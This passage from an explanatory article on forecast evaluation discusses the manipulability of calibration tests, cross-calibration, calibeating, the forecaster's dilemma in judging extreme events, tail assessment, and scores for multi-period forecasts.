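*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) extends the argument to any test that ends after a fixed number of periods. If a forecaster who reports the true probabilities has at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are, then someone who knows only the test can also have at least a 95% chance of passing, on any sequence of outcomes. Foster and Vohra explain that keeping the test secret doesn't help, because the forecaster can treat it as a random choice among known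 tests. Eran Shmaya proved that even without the time limit, an ignorant forecaster can pass essentially any test of this kind that uses only the forecasts and the outcomes.

The prequential principle allows only tests of that kind. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) note in *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests* that an ignorant forecaster cannot pass certain other tests, but that these require predictions for circumstances that have not yet arisen. For example, the evaluator could ask today for two forecasts for Wednesday, one in case Tuesday is wet and one in case it is dry.

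These theorems show that a winning strategy exists, but not that anyone can find it. In Foster and Vohra's game, a forecaster with 11 allowed forecasts and only ten days has $11^{1023}$ fixed rules to randomise over. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) describes a test that runs quickly but that an ignorant forecaster could fool only by solving computationally difficult problems. Such difficulty does little to protect ordinary calibration tests, since simple methods such as hedging are enough to pass them.

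A pass mark for a proper score wouldn't solve the problem either. If the evaluator required an average Brier score $(p - y)^2$ below 0.20, even a forecaster who knew the true probability would fail in a place where every day has a 50% chance of rain, because the best expected score there is 0.25.

### Testing forecasters against each other

The evaluator can learn more by comparing forecasters. Foster and Hart's *Calibeating* (2022) gives an example in which it rains only on odd days. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, and another always says 50%. Both are calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

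In 2008, Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed a test that groups the days by both forecasters' forecasts. In the example, it always rains on the days when the first forecaster says 100% and the second says 50%, so the second fails. In *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015), Strähl and Ziegel explain that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass this test if the record is infinite, whatever the other forecaster does. They also describe a 2008 test by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, which an uninformed forecaster is unlikely to pass if an informed one takes part. If every forecaster is uninformed, comparing them can't reveal what an informed one would have known.

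Feinberg and Stewart's test also needs a huge amount of data, because it requires the right frequency in every combination of forecasts that occurs, and some combinations are very rare. Strähl and Ziegel simulated the test with two forecasters and five forecast ranges, which gives 25 combinations. One forecaster always named the range containing the true probability, but passed in only 11% of simulations with 10,000 periods and 85% with a million periods, which is more than 2,700 years of daily forecasts.

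Strähl and Ziegel extend the idea to forecasts of whole distributions by requiring a forecaster's PIT to be uniform whatever the other forecasters predict. The climatological forecaster passes every calibration check when judged alone, but it fails this one when the ideal forecaster is included, because the ideal forecaster's median helps predict whether the outcome will fall above or below the climatological median.

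### Adding calibration to someone else's forecasts

Foster and Hart argue that a forecaster's expertise lies in sorting periods into groups with similar outcomes. They therefore combine the first two terms of the earlier split of the Brier score, uncertainty minus discrimination, into a refinement score. This score is the average variance of outcomes within groups of periods that received the same forecast. The rest of the Brier score is the calibration error, which is the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency of rain in its group.

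Suppose a forecaster in the alternating weather gives a 75% chance of rain before every wet day and 25% before every dry one. The refinement score is a perfect 0 because the forecasts separate the wet days from the dry ones, but the calibration error is 1/16 because the probabilities should have been 100% and 0%.

Anyone can correct miscalibrated rain forecasts by replacing each one with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. Foster and Hart prove that, in the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the original calibration error, for any weather and any forecasts. They call this "calibeating".

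Suppose that on each day a forecaster says 70%, it rains with probability 40%, independently of the other days. The expected Brier score on those days is 0.33. If someone keeps the 70% forecast for the first such day and then forecasts the frequency of rain on the previous such days, their expected average score over the first 100 is 0.253, compared with 0.24 for someone who knew the true probability.

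An evaluator looking for expertise should therefore give little credit for calibration alone. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) also argues that calibration can't distinguish an expert from an uninformative procedure. Calibration still matters to users, who need probabilities they can take literally, but another person can supply it by adjusting the forecasts. Such adjustments can't improve the forecasts of someone who always says 50% in the alternating weather, because those forecasts are the same on wet and dry days.

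*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that forecasts which are calibrated in the usual sense also have a calibration error that tends to zero under every bounded proper score. But a forecaster who calibeats another under the Brier score can fail to do so under a different proper score, because the better way of sorting the periods can depend on the score. The running-frequency method avoids this problem for all proper scores whose penalties change gradually enough as the forecast changes.

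### Judging only the crises

People often judge forecasts only after something extreme has happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) mentions the praise for economists who predicted the 2008 financial crisis and the prosecution of Italian scientists for not warning the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake. Judging forecasts this way rewards exaggeration, as does scoring only the days with floods in the earlier example.

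They demonstrate this with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes, $y = \mu + \varepsilon$, where $\mu$ has a variance of 1/3 and the noise $\varepsilon$ has a variance of 2/3. The perfect forecaster knows $\mu$ and issues $N(\mu, 2/3)$. The unconditional forecaster always issues $N(0, 1)$, and the extremist issues $N(\mu + 2.5, 2/3)$. The table compares each forecaster's score over all periods with its score over the roughly 5% of periods when the outcome exceeded 1.64.

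| Forecaster | CRPS, all periods | CRPS, extreme outcomes only | Logarithmic score, all periods | Logarithmic score, extreme outcomes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on extreme outcomes. A very high outcome usually requires positive noise as well as a high $\mu$, and no forecaster can predict the noise. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecaster's median is 0.67 on average, while the extremist's is 3.17, which is slightly closer. The extremist loses this advantage when outcomes are highly predictable, because the perfect forecaster's median is then close even to extreme outcomes.

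The problem affects sales forecasts as well as disaster forecasts. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, gives the example of a supermarket. If an evaluator looks only at items that sold nothing, every forecast of average sales will have been too high, because any item that might sell has average sales above zero. Tichy recommends grouping the items by forecast instead. Items with forecasts of about ten should sell about ten on average.

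Lerch and colleagues found the same effect in forecasts of US economic growth from 1985 to mid-2011. For the current quarter, a model whose parameters and volatility could change over time had a better CRPS (0.292) than one with fixed volatility (0.330). In the roughly 10% of quarters with growth below 0.1%, the fixed-volatility model had a slightly better CRPS (0.654 against 0.659) and a clearly better logarithmic score. For quarters of high inflation, all four models they tested appeared to forecast better a year ahead than for the current quarter.

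The CRPS with weighted thresholds, described earlier, avoids this problem. With all the weight on growth below 0.1%, the more flexible model was ahead again, at 0.052 against 0.062. The censored likelihood score does something similar with the logarithmic score. For values above a threshold $r$, it is

$$S(F, y) = \begin{cases} -\log f(y) & \text{if } y > r, \\ -\log F(r) & \text{if } y \le r. \end{cases}$$

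The second line penalises false alarms. In the simulation with a threshold of 1.64, the perfect forecaster scores 0.16, the unconditional forecaster 0.20 and the extremist 2.21.

Weighted scores do not necessarily need less data than the ordinary logarithmic score. If one of two forecasters is exactly right, the Neyman-Pearson lemma implies that comparing their ordinary logarithmic scores is close to the best possible test. Weighted scores can also favour the wrong forecaster if no outcome exceeds the threshold. Suppose the true chance of exceeding it is 5% per period, and two forecasters say 5% and 1%. There is a 36% chance that no outcome exceeds it in 20 periods. The censored score, where lower is better, would then be 0.051 for the correct forecaster and 0.010 for the other. Lerch and colleagues found in simulations that this can lead tests to favour forecasts with tails that are too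 light.

### The far tails

Even an infinite record of scores may barely distinguish a forecast with the wrong tails from the truth. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove this for every proper score with finite expected penalties. Let $G$ be the true distribution and $F$ one with a much heavier tail, and suppose a forecaster issues the mixture $F_\lambda = (1-\lambda)G + \lambda F$. If the outcomes came from $F_\lambda$, propriety would mean that issuing $G$ could not do better:

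$$(1-\lambda)\,S(F_\lambda, G) + \lambda\,S(F_\lambda, F) \le (1-\lambda)\,S(G, G) + \lambda\,S(G, F).$$

Propriety also means that $S(F_\lambda, F)$ is at least $S(F, F)$. Substituting this and rearranging gives

$$S(F_\lambda, G) - S(G, G) \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,\bigl(S(G, F) - S(F, F)\bigr).$$

The right-hand side shrinks to zero with $\lambda$, but however small $\lambda$ is, the mixture's tail eventually behaves like that of $F$.

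For example, suppose the true distribution is $N(0, 1)$ and the forecast is a mixture of 99.9% $N(0, 1)$ and 0.1% Student's t with two degrees of freedom, a heavy-tailed distribution with infinite variance. The expected CRPS is only about 0.00000002 higher than for the true distribution, and the logarithmic score is worse by at most about 0.001 in any period. Yet the forecast probability of an outcome above 10 is about 1 in 200,000, while the true probability is about 1 in $10^{23}$.

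The opposite mistake, issuing $N(0, 1)$ when the mixture is the truth, is more dangerous. The CRPS difference is just as small. The expected logarithmic score is infinite, but the evaluator won't notice until an extreme outcome occurs. In 1,000 periods, the chance of any outcome more than 5 units from zero is only about 4%.

Reporting only a summary of the tail, such as the tail index, doesn't avoid the problem either. The tail index describes how quickly the probability of extreme values declines, and in a mixture the component with the heaviest tail determines it, however small that component's weight. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that such summaries are not elicitable. The variance isn't elicitable either, but an evaluator can calculate it from the mean and the mean square, which are. Under mild conditions, the tail index can't be calculated from any finite set of elicitable summaries.

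Users often need a less extreme quantity, such as the 99% quantile or the probability of a flood above a certain level, and proper scores can assess forecasts of these. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) warns that evaluating rare events can still require large samples.

Allen and colleagues propose checking the tail separately, with two conditions that should hold as the threshold $t$ rises. Outcomes above $t$ should occur as often as the forecasts imply, and they should exceed $t$ by the right amounts. For the second check, the evaluator calculates an excess PIT for each outcome above $t$:

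$$u = \frac{F(y) - F(t)}{1 - F(t)}.$$

Suppose a forecast gives a 5% chance of more than 30 mm of rain and a 1% chance of more than 50 mm. If 50 mm falls, the excess PIT at a threshold of 30 mm is $(0.99 - 0.95)/0.05 = 0.8$. For correct forecasts, these values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

The second check avoids the forecaster's dilemma even though it uses only extreme outcomes, because the true distribution still gives uniform values after this selection. The first check also detects the extremist, whose forecasts imply that 80% of outcomes will exceed 1.64 when only 5% do.

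Neither check is enough on its own. A forecaster can give every extreme outcome three times its true probability and still get uniform excess PITs, because the factor of three cancels in the formula. Allen and colleagues also describe a misinformed forecaster who fails only the second check. Each outcome has an exponential distribution with a random rate, and the forecaster issues an exponential distribution with a different random rate drawn from the same distribution. The frequency of extreme outcomes therefore matches the average forecast probability. But extreme outcomes usually happen when the true rate is low, which the forecaster doesn't know, so they are much larger than forecast. If the rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, 10% of outcomes exceed a threshold of 9, and 68% of their excess PITs are above 0.9.

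Excess PITs show what is wrong with a forecast's tail, which an average score doesn't, but they don't solve the shortage of tail data. If 1% of outcomes exceed the threshold, 1,000 periods give about ten excess PITs.

### Paths through several periods

Scoring each period separately also ignores how the periods are related. Suppose two forecasters both give a 50% chance of rain for each of the next seven days. One thinks the days will be all wet or all dry, and the other thinks they are independent. Their daily scores will be identical whatever happens, but the first gives a dry week a 50% chance and the second gives it less than 1%. The difference matters to a farmer deciding whether to irrigate.

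To detect it, the forecasters have to issue a joint distribution for the whole week, and the evaluator has to score that. Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, compare several scores for this purpose. The energy score extends the CRPS by replacing the distance between two numbers with the straight-line distance between two paths:

$$\text{ES}(F, \mathbf{y}) = \mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{X} - \mathbf{y}\| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{X} - \mathbf{X}'\|,$$

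where $\mathbf{y}$ is the observed path and $\mathbf{X}$ and $\mathbf{X}'$ are independent draws from the forecast. The variogram score looks at differences between periods. In its simplest form, it is

$$\text{VS}(F, \mathbf{y}) = \sum_{i<j}\bigl(|y_i - y_j| - \mathbb{E}\,|X_i - X_j|\bigr)^2.$$

The Dawid-Sebastiani score uses only the forecast's means, variances and correlations, and the logarithmic score uses the joint density at the observed path.

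The table shows the expected scores for temperatures on two days. Each day's temperature follows $N(0, 1)$, and the true correlation between the two temperatures is 0.9. Both forecasters issue the correct distribution for each day, but one assumes the days are independent.

| Score | Correct forecast | Forecast with independent days |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two daily CRPS values | 1.13 | 1.13 |
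| Energy score | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Variogram score | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| Dawid-Sebastiani score | 0.34 | 2.00 |
| Logarithmic score | 2.01 | 2.84 |

The energy score changes by only 4%, and an earlier study had concluded that it was poor at detecting wrong correlations. Ziel and Berk point out that judging this requires knowing both the size of the change and how much the scores vary from one path to the next. Using Diebold-Mariano tests, they found that the energy score performed comparably well.

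It is also strictly proper, whereas the variogram and Dawid-Sebastiani scores are only proper. A forecast that is 10 °C too warm every day gets the same variogram score as one without that error, because the differences between days are the same. The logarithmic score is strictly proper too, but many forecasting models don't provide a joint density.

Ziel and Berk also propose scoring the dependence separately. They multiply a score for the individual periods by a score for the copula, the joint distribution of the PITs, which describes only how the periods depend on each other. In their tests, the method distinguished very clearly between correct and incorrect dependence. But the exact calculation requires the true distribution for each period, so evaluators have to approximate it.

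Evaluators can also use an ordinary score if they know which feature of the path matters to users. In the rain example, they could score the forecast number of wet days with the CRPS. If the whole week is dry, the forecaster who expected a single weather system scores 1.75 and the other scores 2.77. If three days are wet, the first still scores 1.75 and the other scores 0.36. Scoring the count gives only one outcome per week instead of seven, and it can't show whether a forecaster put the wet days in the right order.
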